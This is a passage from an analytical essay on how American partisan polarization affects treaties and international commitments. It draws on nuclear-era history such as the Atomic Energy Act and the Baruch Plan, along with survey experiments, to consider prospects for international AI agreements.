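Political commitments are harder to count. Congress amended its 1972 reporting law in 2022, as the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026) explains. The State Department then reported 311 unclassified agreements and non-binding instruments between October 2023 and March 2025, nearly a third of them late, according to the Cato Institute's *Congress Can't Police Foreign Deals It Doesn't Know About*. The law exempts the Defense Department, which identified more than 6,000 non-binding agreements in response to a lawsuit. The growth rate of such commitments cannot be determined without comparable figures for earlier decades. They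 seem to suit the current administration. The American Presidency Project lists a series of them from 2025, including frameworks with Thailand on trade and with Australia on critical minerals.

The executive agreements that substitute for treaties tend not to last as long. In a draft of *Giving the Treaty a Purpose*, Nyarko tracked all 7,966 agreements in the State Department's annual lists from 1982 to 2012. His curves imply that a typical treaty had about a 14 percent chance of ending within that period, compared with 40 percent for an executive agreement. (His figures of 15 and 50 percent are cumulative hazards, which run higher than probabilities.) The difference remained after he allowed for subject, partner country, divided government and the president's strength in the Senate. Nyarko reached the same conclusion in the 2019 published version, which compared treaties with executive agreements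 authorized by Congress.

Nyarko takes this as evidence that a hard-won Senate vote signals serious commitment. Another possible explanation is that presidents choose the treaty form for promises they already expect to last. An agreement can also end without being broken. The START I nuclear treaty, for example, left the State Department's list because it expired in 2009.

### Who leaves, and when

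About a fifth of the agreements in Nyarko's data had ended by 2012, but that figure includes both expiries and withdrawals, so it cannot show how often presidents withdraw. The prominent withdrawals are few enough to compare individually.

Presidents have sometimes left their own party's agreements and kept the other party's, which suggests that a change of party is not the main cause of withdrawals. Some withdrawals did cross party lines. Trump left the Paris climate agreement and the Iran nuclear deal, both negotiated under Obama, and Biden ended agreements on asylum seekers that Trump had made with three Central American governments. But George W. Bush withdrew from Richard Nixon's treaty limiting missile defenses, and Trump withdrew from Ronald Reagan's ban on intermediate-range missiles after accusing Russia of violating it. Trump has also moved to leave the UN climate convention, which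 George H. W. Bush signed. Biden carried out Trump's agreement with the Taliban to withdraw from Afghanistan, although several months late.

A change of party in the White House therefore predicts withdrawal best on issues where the parties already disagree. Trump accounts for so many of the recent cases that his party's influence is hard to separate from his own. *Personality and adherence to international agreements* attributes his hostility to agreements partly to his personality. It argues that leaders who believe strongly in their own ability to control events are more likely to challenge constraints. If that is right, foreign governments have more reason to worry about who wins the next presidential election than about American elections in general.

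### Votes in Congress

Treaties are a small part of what Congress decides about foreign policy, and its other foreign policy decisions are less partisan. A study of nearly 3,000 important votes since the end of the Cold War, in a collection that Friedrichs and Tama introduced in 2022, finds that severe polarization is the exception in foreign policy. It also finds that Congress divides less over international issues than over domestic ones.

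Friedrichs and Tama report large or growing gaps between the parties on climate change, immigration and arms control. On trade and the president's powers, divisions within each party matter at least as much. In votes on the use of force under Obama and Trump, for example, progressives and anti-establishment conservatives often broke with their leaders and voted together to restrain the president. Lawmakers have also adapted to gridlock by attaching spending limits to budget bills, which have to pass. They can use these limits to stop a president from acting abroad, but not to create an international agreement.

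Bipartisan votes can also come late, and the delay can matter to a partner waiting for American help. In *America's Polarization and the Challenges of Confronting Russia* (2025), Friedrichs describes how Republican divisions held up military aid to Ukraine for months while Ukrainian troops ran short of ammunition. The House passed the aid in April 2024 by 311 to 112. Every Democrat who voted supported it, but more Republicans opposed than supported it.

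It is unclear where AI falls in this pattern, because the votes studied cover established subjects and Congress has voted on few international questions about AI.

### Five cases

The averages hide how differently division can work from one agreement to the next.

| Case | What happened | President and Senate majority | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | Approved 83–0 in 1988 | Reagan; Democrats | None: the United States led |
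| Kyoto Protocol | Senate objected in advance, 95–0, in 1997 | Clinton; Republicans | Blockage without division, then unwillingness |
| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty | Rejected 48–51 in 1999 | Clinton; Republicans | Blockage |
| Paris climate agreement | Joined 2016, left 2020, rejoined 2021, left 2026 | No Senate vote | Reversal |
| Iran nuclear deal | 47 senators wrote to Iran in 2015; Trump left in 2018 | Obama; Republicans | Attempt to create foreign doubt, then reversal |

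The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. The United States had banned them in most aerosol sprays in 1978 and pressed for deeper cuts than European governments wanted. DuPont, the largest producer, came to support international limits, and American companies stood to sell the substitutes. The Senate approved the treaty unanimously, although the president's party was in the minority. Some of this consensus remained in 2022, when the Senate approved an amendment covering a newer group of chemicals by 69 to 27, with support from 21 Republicans and, again, from industry. AI companies might similarly support an international rule that held their foreign competitors to requirements the companies already faced under American law.

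Less partisanship would not have led the United States to ratify the Kyoto climate protocol, because its terms had almost no support in the Senate. Five months before governments agreed on the protocol, senators resolved 95–0 that the United States should not sign one that bound rich countries unless it also bound developing countries over the same period, or one that would seriously harm the economy. The resolution had no legal force, and Clinton's administration signed the protocol even though it bound only rich countries, but never submitted it to the Senate. George W. Bush rejected it in 2001. The unanimous vote exaggerates the agreement among senators, since some who wanted a climate treaty, such as John Kerry, also voted for the resolution.

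The nuclear test ban is the clearest case of the Senate blocking a treaty. Clinton was the first leader to sign the treaty, which bans all nuclear explosions, and he wanted it ratified. Only four Republican senators voted for it and no Democrat voted against it, leaving it far short of the two-thirds it needed. The senators disagreed about substance, including whether inspectors could detect small tests and whether the United States could maintain its warheads without testing. But 62 of them had signed a letter asking to postpone the vote, which went ahead because a handful of Republicans refused. Presidents of both parties then kept to a voluntary moratorium on nuclear tests for at least the next two decades, but without ratification they could not promise other countries that the United States would continue to do so.

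Obama's negotiators designed the Paris agreement to avoid a vote like that one. Roll Call's *Treaty Semantics, Senate Politics and the Paris Climate Talks* (2015) reported that foreign diplomats knew "full well" how strongly Senate Republicans resisted promises about future American behavior. The agreement left each country's emissions target non-binding, and at the last minute the Americans had one "shall" changed to "should". Obama could then join without the Senate's consent. Because his negotiators had expected the Senate to block a treaty, they had produced an agreement that was easy to reverse. Trump announced in June 2017 that he would leave, Biden rejoined in 2021, and Trump's second withdrawal took effect in January 2026. The day after it did, a senator introduced a bill to require Senate consent before the country could enter or re-enter any climate agreement. Its 23 cosponsors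 were all Republicans, according to AIP's *No Climate Treaties Act of 2026* (2026).

In March 2015, during the nuclear talks, 47 of the 54 Republican senators tried to influence Iran directly by signing Tom Cotton's letter to its leaders. Bob Corker, chair of the Foreign Relations Committee, did not sign. He was working with Democrats on the law that let Congress review any deal, which passed the Senate 98–1 in May, with only Cotton against. In September, 58 senators voted to move ahead with a resolution rejecting the deal, two short of the 60 they needed. Obama's agreement therefore took effect even though a majority of the Senate opposed it.

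The letter's warning came true in 2018, partly because the Republicans who had issued it by then had the power to carry it out. Republicans repeated the warning in 2022, when Biden tried to revive the agreement. Senator Marco Rubio said that non-treaty agreements were "very likely to vanish with the election of a new president", according to Roll Call's *The Senate's treaty oversight has atrophied just as it's needed most* (2022). In the same statement he defended the NATO treaty, which he was working with the Democrat Tim Kaine to protect. In December 2023, Congress passed their proposal, which bars a president from leaving NATO without the approval of two-thirds of the Senate or a new law.

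## How much agreement lay behind early nuclear regulation, and what it achieved

Nuclear weapons policy is the standard example of domestic agreement helping the United States lead abroad. In *The End of Inhibition?*, Anderson, Bell and Tretter (2023) argue that American success in slowing the spread of nuclear weapons rested on material power, legitimacy in the eyes of other countries, and domestic consensus. In their account, consensus assured foreign governments that an American promise would outlast the president who made it. It also secured money for programs such as the effort to protect nuclear material in the former Soviet Union, led in the Senate by Republican Richard Lugar and Democrat Sam Nunn. And it gave presidents of both parties a shared justification for policies that were in tension, such as keeping a large arsenal while urging other countries to do without one.

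Their argument covers the period since 1945, but in the first year Congress passed a law on atomic energy even though Americans disagreed bitterly about who should control it.

### The Atomic Energy Act of 1946

In October 1945, two months after the bombing of Hiroshima, two Democrats, Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson, introduced a bill to govern atomic energy inside the United States. The Army had helped draft the bill, according to The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, and critics thought it gave the military too much power. The encyclopedia entry *United States Atomic Energy Act of 1946* notes that the bill also set penalties of up to ten years in prison and a $10,000 fine for security breaches. May's committee held hearings on October 9, with witnesses including General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project to build the bomb, and Vannevar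 Bush and James Conant, the senior administrators of wartime science.

Many of the scientists who had built the bomb protested against the bill. TIME's *The Atomic Age* reported that the House committee was flooded with their protests and began to overhaul the bill. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), which studied these years for lessons about technologies such as AI, found that the bill also divided the scientists. Bush, Conant and J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of the Los Alamos laboratory, supported it, while most of the rank and file opposed it.

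In December, Brien McMahon, a Democratic senator from Connecticut, introduced a rival bill that put civilians in charge. President Truman dropped the May-Johnson bill and backed McMahon's. In *Letter to Senator McMahon*, Truman (1946) called for a law "with utmost speed" and wanted the new commission to be ready to carry out any international agreement on inspection or nuclear materials.

The White House released the letter on February 2, 1946. Later that month, news broke that Soviet spies had been gathering atomic secrets in Canada and the United States. Zaidi and Dafoe think Groves may have leaked the story, though other historians suspect the FBI. Support for military control rose, and Truman stopped pressing for civilian control. In March, Arthur Vandenberg, a leading Republican on foreign policy, proposed an amendment that would have let a board of officers review much of the civilian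 commission's work. After public protests, he accepted a narrower version in which the officers would advise on military applications and the civilians would make the final decisions.

The Senate passed the amended bill by voice vote on June 1, in little more than two hours, according to TIME. The House passed its own version 265 to 79 on July 20. Both houses agreed on a compromise on July 26, and Truman signed it on August 1.

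These votes make the agreement look broader than it was. A voice vote records no names, so it doesn't show how many senators disliked the bill. In the House, 77 percent voted for an amended version, but negotiators from the two houses then removed most of the amendments, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, which describes the debate over military control as "sometimes bitter". The fight resumed within months. *Atomic Shield* (Hewlett and Duncan, 1972), an official history of the new Atomic Energy Commission, begins with the Senate hearings on the commission's members, which lasted from January to March 1947. Senator Robert Taft, a powerful Republican, opposed the nominee for chairman, David Lilienthal, whom critics accused of being soft on communism. The Senate confirmed Lilienthal in April, with Vandenberg's support.

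Neither side in 1946 disputed that the federal government should own the technology. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* gave it ownership of the materials that can fuel a bomb and the power to license related facilities. Wu (1972), in *The Baruch Plan*, a study for the House Foreign Affairs Committee, calls this an unprecedented intrusion into private enterprise. Few companies had anything to lose, because there was no nuclear power industry yet. Congress acknowledged in the Act's opening section that the effect of civilian atomic energy on society "cannot now be determined".

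The other point of agreement was secrecy, where the scientists lost much of what they had fought for. McMahon's original bill had a section on the "dissemination" of information, which senators rewrote after the spy scare as a section on "control" of information. The final law created a category called restricted data, covering weapons and bomb materials, and allowed the death penalty for passing it on with intent to injure the United States.

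Opinion polls could have supported either secrecy or cooperation. Zaidi and Dafoe report that in September 1945 about 70 percent of Americans did not want to share the secret of the bomb, although 90 percent thought the country could not keep it for long. In October, only 17 percent favored international control through the UN Security Council, but 67 percent wanted the major powers to agree never to use atomic bombs in war. Promising not to use the bomb would have required less of the United States than handing control to an international body, so the 67 percent figure is not evidence that the public supported what American diplomats were about to propose.

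Congress also gave itself a permanent role in atomic policy by creating the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which had exclusive jurisdiction over nuclear bills and lasted until 1977. The Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations* describes it as the only permanent joint committee in modern times that could write legislation. This is close to the early, formal role for legislators that Lisa Martin favors, concentrated in a single committee.

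### The broken promise to Britain

British scientists worked on the Manhattan Project as junior partners. In 1943 Roosevelt and Churchill signed a secret executive agreement to cooperate on atomic energy during the war, and in 1944 they agreed to continue full collaboration after the war. In November 1945 Truman accepted the principle of "full and effective cooperation" with Britain and Canada. But when the British asked for help building production plants, he told them in April 1946 that the phrase covered only basic science.

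The Atomic Energy Act then made the wider cooperation illegal. It banned exchanging information on industrial uses of atomic energy with any country until Congress declared, by joint resolution, that effective international safeguards were in place. Wu concludes that the United States could no longer comply with the agreements as the British understood them. Britain had already restarted its own bomb project and tested a weapon in October 1952. Congress did not permit close cooperation on weapons again until 1958.

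Polarization does not explain this reversal. Roosevelt and Truman belonged to the same party, and Truman had narrowed the promise before Congress acted. Zaidi and Dafoe emphasize secrecy instead. Most American policymakers, including Truman at first, did not know about the wartime agreement, so it had few defenders when Congress wrote the law. The two parties' shared wish to protect the bomb's secrets then worked against Britain by turning Truman's refusal into a legal ban.

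The cutoff can also be seen as leadership. Anderson and colleagues cite it as early evidence that the United States was committed to preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, even to a wartime ally. The government pursued that goal consistently, but doing so meant breaking its promise to Britain.

### From the Acheson-Lilienthal report to the Baruch Plan

While Congress argued over the domestic law, the State Department worked on an international plan. Secretary of State James Byrnes had angered powerful members of Congress in late 1945 by leaving them out of his atomic diplomacy. In January 1946 he appointed a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, partly to keep the subject from passing to Congress. Its other members were Bush, Conant, Groves and the former War Department official John McCloy. Lilienthal, who then ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government power company, led a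 board of consultants that wrote most of the committee's report. Oppenheimer taught the other consultants the physics and led the drafting.

The consultants thought inspection alone would not work. If governments could legally refine uranium for power stations, inspectors would have to judge whether each refinery also served a bomb program. They proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium mines and refineries and run every dangerous plant. Any refinery outside its control would then be a violation, whatever its purpose. The authority would spread its plants among several countries so that no country would gain a decisive advantage by seizing those on its territory.

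The consultants disagreed with Acheson's committee about how to establish international control. Bush argued that if the United States gave up its bombs in one step, the Soviet Union's large army would make it the stronger power. The American armed forces had shrunk to about 3 million by June 1946. Groves wanted a detailed timetable showing what position the United States would be in if another country cheated. The consultants feared that such a timetable would signal distrust of the Soviet Union before talks began, but they reluctantly added a general section on stages. The report also placed too much hope in "denaturing", a way of treating nuclear fuel so that nobody could easily use it in a weapon. Other scientists criticized the idea soon after the report came out in March 1946, and it still has not worked.

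Truman then chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal at the United Nations. Baruch knew little about atomic energy, but Congress and conservatives trusted him. After he pledged in writing that there would be no disclosures without safeguards and no agreement without Congress's consent, the chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee promised to confirm him without a hearing. Putnam's domestic bargaining thus took place before the international bargaining had begun.

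Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for the earlier report and rewrote parts of it. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that he also wanted to protect the United States in case the Soviet Union cheated and to give private companies a larger role. The table compares the two American plans with the Soviet answer, which Andrei Gromyko presented five days after Baruch spoke.

| Issue | Acheson-Lilienthal report, March 1946 | Baruch Plan, June 14, 1946 | Soviet proposal, June 19, 1946 |
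|---|---|---|---|
| Mines and refineries | The international authority owns and runs them | Private industry has a larger role, under license and inspection | No international ownership |
| American bombs | Fate left vague | Destroyed once the authority is working | Destroyed within three months of a treaty |
| Punishing violators | Relies mainly on early warning | Swift and certain penalties, which no country can veto | National laws, with the Security Council veto intact |

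Some of the demands that made the plan unattractive to Moscow came from the earlier report. Baruch wanted a survey of uranium supplies at the start, but Wu shows that the consultants had already called control of raw materials an essential first step. Commerce Secretary Henry Wallace complained that the Soviet Union could bargain only with information about its uranium reserves and the state of its research, and that Washington was asking for both before deciding whether to commit itself.

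Nobody knows whether the Senate would have approved the Baruch Plan. Approval would have required 64 votes if all 96 senators took part. Some evidence suggests that Congress might have accepted a treaty. The Atomic Energy Act provided that an approved international arrangement would override any conflicting provisions, and Baruch's pledge addressed the senators' main fears. But the pledge covered safeguards and consent, and did not commit any senator to giving up the bomb. Republicans won both houses in November 1946, so a treaty signed the next year would have gone to a Senate led by the party that was less favorable to international control.

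### Why the Soviet Union refused

The plan never reached the Senate because it failed abroad. On the last day of 1946 the UN Atomic Energy Commission sent the Security Council a report based largely on American proposals. Ten of the commission's twelve members had approved it, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The majority could not impose the plan, since the Soviet Union had a veto in the Security Council and would have had to open its territory to the new authority. Talks continued without result until November 1949. By then the Soviet Union had tested its own bomb, four years after Hiroshima rather than the twenty Groves had usually predicted.

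Judged by the three tasks of leadership, the United States proposed rules and persuaded most of the commission, but it did not persuade the Soviet Union, whose agreement mattered most. After August 1945, Stalin had committed to building a bomb, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. Stalin also opposed admitting foreign inspectors. Inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would have exposed much of the Soviet military to a rival that already had the bomb.

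The United States was also reluctant to compromise. Baruch and his team preferred no agreement to one that required large concessions. Zaidi and Dafoe find that by mid-1946 the administration was negotiating mainly for propaganda. Many officials expected the American nuclear monopoly to last for years, so they saw little urgency in giving it up.

Zaidi and Dafoe argue that domestic politics still did harm. The fight over the May-Johnson bill allied Republicans with the military, and they remained allied in the debate on international control. It took up the time of scientists who might otherwise have improved the international plan. It also made Baruch's standing with Congress more important than his knowledge of the subject. Yet they call the plan's failure "overdetermined", meaning that several causes were each enough to produce it. They doubt that better-informed, better-organized policymaking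 would have saved the plan without very different relations between the United States and the Soviet Union. If they are right, domestic division made the American offer worse but did not decide the outcome.

Public opinion later helped the military and pushed policymakers toward secrecy, but it first helped the supporters of international cooperation. Zaidi and Dafoe report that domestic pressure led Truman to endorse the principle of international control before Byrnes had tried to get anything from Moscow in return.

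### From Atoms for Peace to the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The United States had more success with a less demanding proposal. In his "Atoms for Peace" speech at the United Nations in December 1953, President Eisenhower proposed an agency to which governments would contribute nuclear material for peaceful use. Unlike the Baruch Plan, his proposal did not require any country to give up its weapons or let an international body own its mines.

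Eisenhower needed a new law to carry this out, because the 1946 Act still restricted cooperation. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 allowed the government to share civilian technology under agreements with other countries, and allowed American companies to build and own reactors under license. Democrats held up the Senate for almost two weeks, largely over whether public or private electricity companies would benefit rather than over foreign cooperation. The government's monopoly had been easy to agree on when there was no nuclear industry, but it became a partisan issue once an industry seemed likely to develop.

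The same Senate came close to restricting the president's power to make international agreements. In February 1954 a constitutional amendment fell one vote short of the two-thirds it needed, with 60 in favor and 31 against. It would have required an act of Congress before an executive agreement could take effect as domestic law. Its original sponsor, John Bricker, was a Republican like President Eisenhower. Bricker later opposed the statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which grew out of Eisenhower's proposal. Opponents of the statute worried about sending nuclear material abroad and about how much control Congress would have over it.

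The Senate approved the statute in 1957 on the condition that the United States would leave the agency if it adopted an amendment to the statute that the Senate had voted to reject. Two more treaties followed in the next twelve years.

| Treaty | President | Senate vote | Votes needed | Votes to spare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA statute, June 1957 | Eisenhower, Republican | 67–19 | 58 | 9 |
| Partial test ban, September 1963 | Kennedy, Democrat | 80–19 | 66 | 14 |
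| Non-Proliferation Treaty, March 1969 | Nixon, Republican | 83–15 | 66 | 17 |

Democrats controlled the Senate for all three votes, so Eisenhower and Nixon both won approval under divided government. Kennedy also needed the other party's support, because the test ban received only 55 Democratic votes, 11 fewer than it needed. It passed with the votes of 25 Republicans. Eleven Democrats and eight Republicans voted against it.

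The majority in 1963 was large partly because the treaty required so little. Kennedy had wanted to ban all nuclear tests, but the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on how many inspections would be enough to detect underground explosions, so they settled on a ban that left underground testing legal. The Joint Chiefs of Staff supported it on the understanding that the United States would keep up a vigorous program of such tests. In 1999, when the parties were more polarized, the Senate rejected a treaty banning all tests. Because that treaty was also stricter, comparing the two votes cannot separate the effect of polarization from the effect of the terms.

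The Non-Proliferation Treaty is the best evidence for the view that consensus made American promises last. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept IAEA inspections, while the five recognized nuclear powers promised to share peaceful nuclear technology and negotiate in good faith toward disarmament. Lyndon Johnson signed the treaty in July 1968. After the Soviet Union invaded Czechoslovakia that August, Richard Nixon, then a presidential candidate, called for a delay, and the Senate put off its vote. Foreign governments had good reason in late 1968 to fear that the next president would abandon the treaty, but once in office Nixon asked the Senate to approve it and then ratified it.

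Anderson and colleagues cite research that credits American policy with helping to slow the spread of nuclear weapons, including by persuading allies such as West Germany, South Korea and Taiwan to give up their programs. There were also failures. Atoms for Peace spread knowledge that could help a weapons program, and India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a reactor that used American heavy water.

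The evidence that early nuclear regulation succeeded is stronger than the evidence that consensus caused its success, because American power was also greatest in the decades when the parties agreed most. In the 1960s, when Washington persuaded West Germany not to seek a bomb, the United States had more than 20 percent of world power on a standard index of military and economic resources. By 2016 it had 13 percent. The United States and the Soviet Union also dominated the nuclear energy market, so they could make buyers accept strict conditions. Of 33 foreign-built reactors begun between 2000 and about 2023, American companies supplied four, while China and Russia supplied 19. In 2014 Vietnam gave Washington only a non-binding statement that it would not enrich uranium, because Japan and Russia were ready to sell it reactors on easier terms, and a more united Congress would not have changed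 that.

Iran is a better case for their argument. After Trump left the 2015 nuclear deal, Iranian negotiators demanded compensation if a later president abandoned a new one. In one survey, 72 percent of Iranians agreed that the experience showed concessions were not worthwhile, because other powers might not keep their side of the deal. Doubt about American politics had led Iran to demand more in return for an agreement, as bargaining theory predicts.

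### How far AI resembles the atom

The most important difference between AI and early nuclear technology is who controls it. In 1946 the federal government owned the bomb, the factories and most of the expertise, so a president could offer to hand them over without asking a company. Private companies build the leading AI systems, and they can lobby Congress to reject whatever an American negotiator promises on their behalf. In this respect AI is closer to the nuclear industry of 1954, when the parties fought over who would profit from it.

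Secrecy also worked differently for nuclear weapons than it does for AI. Basic nuclear physics was public, but the government kept the details of bomb production to itself, which gave it something it could trade and feared losing. Zaidi and Dafoe observe that knowledge of AI is more international and more widely held. Washington can withhold advanced chips, but it has no monopoly on AI that it could offer to end. However, no single official could control the debate about AI as Groves did in the 1940s, when he won arguments by citing secrets his opponents were not allowed to see.

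In the 1940s the United States had one serious rival, which was several years behind. Today China is a close competitor and companies in other countries also build capable models, so an AI agreement would need more signatories to work. Checking compliance may also be harder. Governments could detect nuclear explosions from a distance and track a rare raw material, while much of the work of building an AI model looks like ordinary computing from outside. But today's great powers know more about each other than those of the 1940s did, and Zaidi and Dafoe thought in 2021 that their interests were also less sharply opposed. Tension between the United States and China has made that second advantage less certain.

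The parties disagreed about atomic energy in 1946, but each contained a wide range of views. Zaidi and Dafoe find that liberals generally wanted civilian control and conservatives wanted a larger military role, and that Democrats were more favorable to international control. Yet Democrats sponsored both the military-friendly bill and its civilian rival, McMahon's bill, which the Republican Vandenberg amended and then helped pass. Party lines on AI are also still loose, as the Senate's vote against the moratorium on state AI laws showed, but a senator who breaks with the party today has fewer like-minded colleagues on the other side. Webley-Brown and Sukin (2025), in *Divisions at Home, Broken Promises Abroad?*, also point out that the grave stakes of nuclear policy make it one of the most likely areas for bipartisan agreement. AI policy includes issues such as jobs, copyright and children's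 use of chatbots, where ordinary party politics can have more influence.

The public feared nuclear weapons in 1945 more than it fears AI now because people had seen what the bomb could do. After the destruction of two cities at the end of a world war, officials considered a plan for international ownership of uranium mines reasonable when they would normally have dismissed it. AI has produced no comparable disaster, and its risks are harder to picture. Even a disaster might not produce cooperation, though. Fear of the bomb helped supporters of international control in the autumn of 1945, but within a few months their opponents were benefiting from fear that spies would steal its secrets.

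### What one case can show

Zaidi and Dafoe warn that the early nuclear period is in some ways a single observation. One large shock might have changed the result, for example if Stalin had died in 1945. They recommend studying how people made decisions and putting less weight on the outcome. Historians also know much more about the American side than the Soviet one, which makes it easy to overstate the importance of quarrels in Washington.

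In 1946 the United States passed a major law on a new technology and made an ambitious proposal to the world, both during a domestic political fight. That single case is enough to show that a settled consensus is not always necessary for either. Agreement at home also did not guarantee that the United States would keep its word, as Britain discovered. Consensus may still make leadership more likely or more durable, as the smooth handover of the Non-Proliferation Treaty from Johnson to Nixon suggests.

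Researchers cannot tell from the nuclear record how large that effect is, because agreement between the parties, American power and fear of the Soviet Union rose and fell over many of the same years. They can, however, randomly assign people abroad to read about a more or less divided United States, then compare how far each group trusts American promises.

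## Experiments on how foreign publics judge a divided United States

Experiments can separate foreigners' doubts about American division from their dislike of a particular president, which ordinary polls cannot do. Researchers randomly assign some respondents to read about division. If the groups are large enough, they will be alike in most other ways, so researchers can attribute a difference in their answers to the text. The two experiments that bear most directly on American division concern security and foreign policy in general, and neither mentions AI.

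### A reminder of polarization in Britain

In October 2018, Myrick surveyed about 2,000 British adults online, using quotas for sex, age and region. A control group of 843 read nothing about American politics. Everyone else read one of two versions of a text saying that Americans and their elected officials had become more polarized. The preference version described disagreements over abortion, gun laws and taxes, and politicians who voted with their own party. The affective version described Americans who did not want their children to marry someone from the other party, and politicians who posted hateful messages about opponents. Neither version mentioned foreign policy.

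Respondents then rated six statements on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Myrick worded three of them negatively and reversed their scores, so a higher number always means a better opinion of the United States.

| Statement, in its positive form | Control group average | Effect of preference text | Effect of affective text |
|---|---|---|---|
| The US would come to my country's aid | 4.75 | −0.13 | −0.15 |
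| The US keeps its commitments to foreign countries | 3.24 | −0.03 | −0.03 |
| My country should partner with the US in future agreements | 4.33 | −0.18 | −0.03 |
| The US will be a reliable future partner | 3.85 | −0.22 | −0.08 |
| I trust the US to do what is right in international politics | 3.29 | −0.20 | −0.08 |
| We should look to the US for global leadership | 3.10 | −0.17 | +0.01 |

Three of the twelve effects are statistically significant at the 5 percent level, meaning that chance alone would produce effects that large less than one time in twenty. All three come from the preference text and are small. They concern future agreements, reliability and trust. For example, people who read the preference text were about 7 percentage points more likely to say the United States would not be a reliable partner.

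Myrick concludes that polarization does more damage to future cooperation than to existing commitments. She also concludes that disagreement over policy worries the British more than hostility between the parties does, because such disagreement makes American policy harder to predict.

The evidence for both conclusions is only weak. The preference text lowered belief that the United States would come to Britain's aid by 0.13, and it lowered support for future agreements by only slightly more, 0.18. With a sample of this size, one effect can be statistically significant and the other not, even if there is no real difference between them. Myrick's standard errors also imply that the effects of the two texts do not differ significantly from each other on any of the six statements.

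Both texts made respondents more likely to say that Republicans and Democrats seldom agree, and neither changed their view of how often the Conservative and Labour parties agree. But the control group already thought that the American parties rarely agreed, so respondents learned little from the texts, which may be one reason the effects are small. Myrick suggests that the affective text's effects may also be small because the British were used to partisan hostility at home after the Brexit referendum.

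### An imagined government in 2028

In August 2024, Webley-Brown and Sukin asked people in five countries to imagine a US government in 2028 and varied its features at random. The president was a Republican or a Democrat, and was moderate or "very partisan", which the survey defined as holding extreme beliefs. Republicans or Democrats controlled Congress, so the government was divided whenever the president belonged to the other party. The public was highly polarized or not very polarized, depending on how far apart Democrats' and Republicans' beliefs were. This is preference polarization, as in Myrick's first text. Respondents read definitions beforehand, and the survey removed anyone who twice failed questions about them.

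The text of their September 2025 draft gives the sample as 6,009 people, but its tables list 6,740: 2,284 Americans, 1,972 Britons, 1,192 Indians, 921 Australians and 371 Israelis. The main results cover 6,099 of them and are adjusted for characteristics such as age, income and ideology. The table shows, in percentage points, how much each feature changed the share of people who answered positively.

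| Feature of the imagined government | Favorable view of it | Its promise to protect my country is reliable | It could prevent a nuclear attack on NATO | It could prevent a nuclear attack on the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly polarized public | −17.6 | −5.3 | −2.8 | −3.1 |
| Very partisan president | −14.6 | −4.0 | −1.9 | −2.0 |
| Divided government | −8.7 | −4.0 | −1.8 | −1.7 |
| Democratic Congress | +4.1 | +0.2 | −0.9 | −1.6 |
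| Democratic president | +1.1 | +0.1 | −1.5 | −1.4 |

Polarization among the American public reduced respondents' favorable views of the United States by 17.6 points, but it reduced their belief in the American promise of protection by only 5.3 points. The second result is the relevant one for foreign doubt about American commitments, since a government can dislike another and still rely on its word. The president's party did not significantly affect these answers.

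A polarized public reduced confidence about as much when the question was about conventional attacks. Confidence that the government could prevent one fell 2.9 points for NATO and 3.7 points for the United States. Divided government had no significant effect on either answer.

Some of the smaller effects are less certain than the draft suggests. Webley-Brown and Sukin clustered their standard errors by country to account for similar answers from people in the same country. This method needs many more than five countries to work well, and with so few it can make estimates look too precise. The standard error for the effect of polarization on preventing a nuclear attack on NATO was 0.2 points, but simply comparing two halves of a sample this size would give a little over 1 point. With a standard error that large, the effects on favorability and on the promise of protection remain clear, but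 the effects of divided government on preventing nuclear attacks, at 1.8 and 1.7 points, could easily be due to chance.

The draft charts the effects of polarization by country, but its main estimates also combine foreigners with Americans, who make up a third of the sample. Americans may react more strongly to the government in question because they live under it. If a polarized public had reduced favorability by 25 points among Americans, for instance, the average reduction in the other four countries would be about 14 points. The question about protection was also worded slightly differently for Americans, referring to the promise to "its allies". Because the survey was in English everywhere, its Indian and Israeli respondents are unlikely to represent their countries as a whole.

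In June 2025, five months into Trump's second term, Webley-Brown and Sukin repeated a shorter version of the survey with 790 people in Britain and 800 in the United States. They report broadly similar results, which makes it less likely that the original findings in those two countries depended on Biden being president.

The study has since appeared in *International Studies Quarterly*. Webley-Brown and Sukin blamed partisanship, polarization and divided government alike in the draft's abstract, but they single out polarization in the published one. They also now call the president's partisanship "presidential ideology", which fits better because their survey described a president with extreme beliefs, and people may object to extremism whether or not the country is divided.

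The two experiments found effects of nearly the same size on belief in existing American commitments. Webley-Brown and Sukin found that polarization weakened belief in American protection by about 0.11 standard deviations. Myrick found an effect of about 0.08 standard deviations on the belief that the United States would defend Britain. Her result was not statistically significant, but her survey was smaller and could not reliably detect an effect of that size. It is therefore poor evidence that old promises are safe from polarization, although her argument that new ones are more exposed may still be right.

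### Speed, scrutiny and divided government

Webley-Brown and Sukin started from two ideas about what allies want from Washington. Allies who value a fast, unobstructed response to crises should prefer unified government, and might even welcome a partisan president whose supporters will back almost anything. Allies who value checks on rash decisions should prefer a moderate president, and might welcome divided government because it forces the president to win votes from the other party.

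Most of the results fit the scrutiny explanation better. Respondents rated the partisan president and the polarized public lower, although both could give a president a freer hand. Those who expected a moderate foreign policy were 8.6 points more likely to view the government favorably, and those who expected a hawkish one were 7.3 points less likely. Both figures are only correlations, because respondents formed their own expectations.

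The results on divided government are harder to explain. In their written answers, respondents complained that it would lead to slow decisions and poor coordination. But Webley-Brown and Sukin measured speed by asking how hawkish the government's foreign policy would be, and respondents expected a divided government to be slightly more hawkish than a unified one. If hawkishness stood for speed, they should have expected it to be less hawkish. Webley-Brown and Sukin say they link the two only cautiously. The measure would not work at all for AI, where a government could adopt a testing standard quickly without being aggressive toward anyone.

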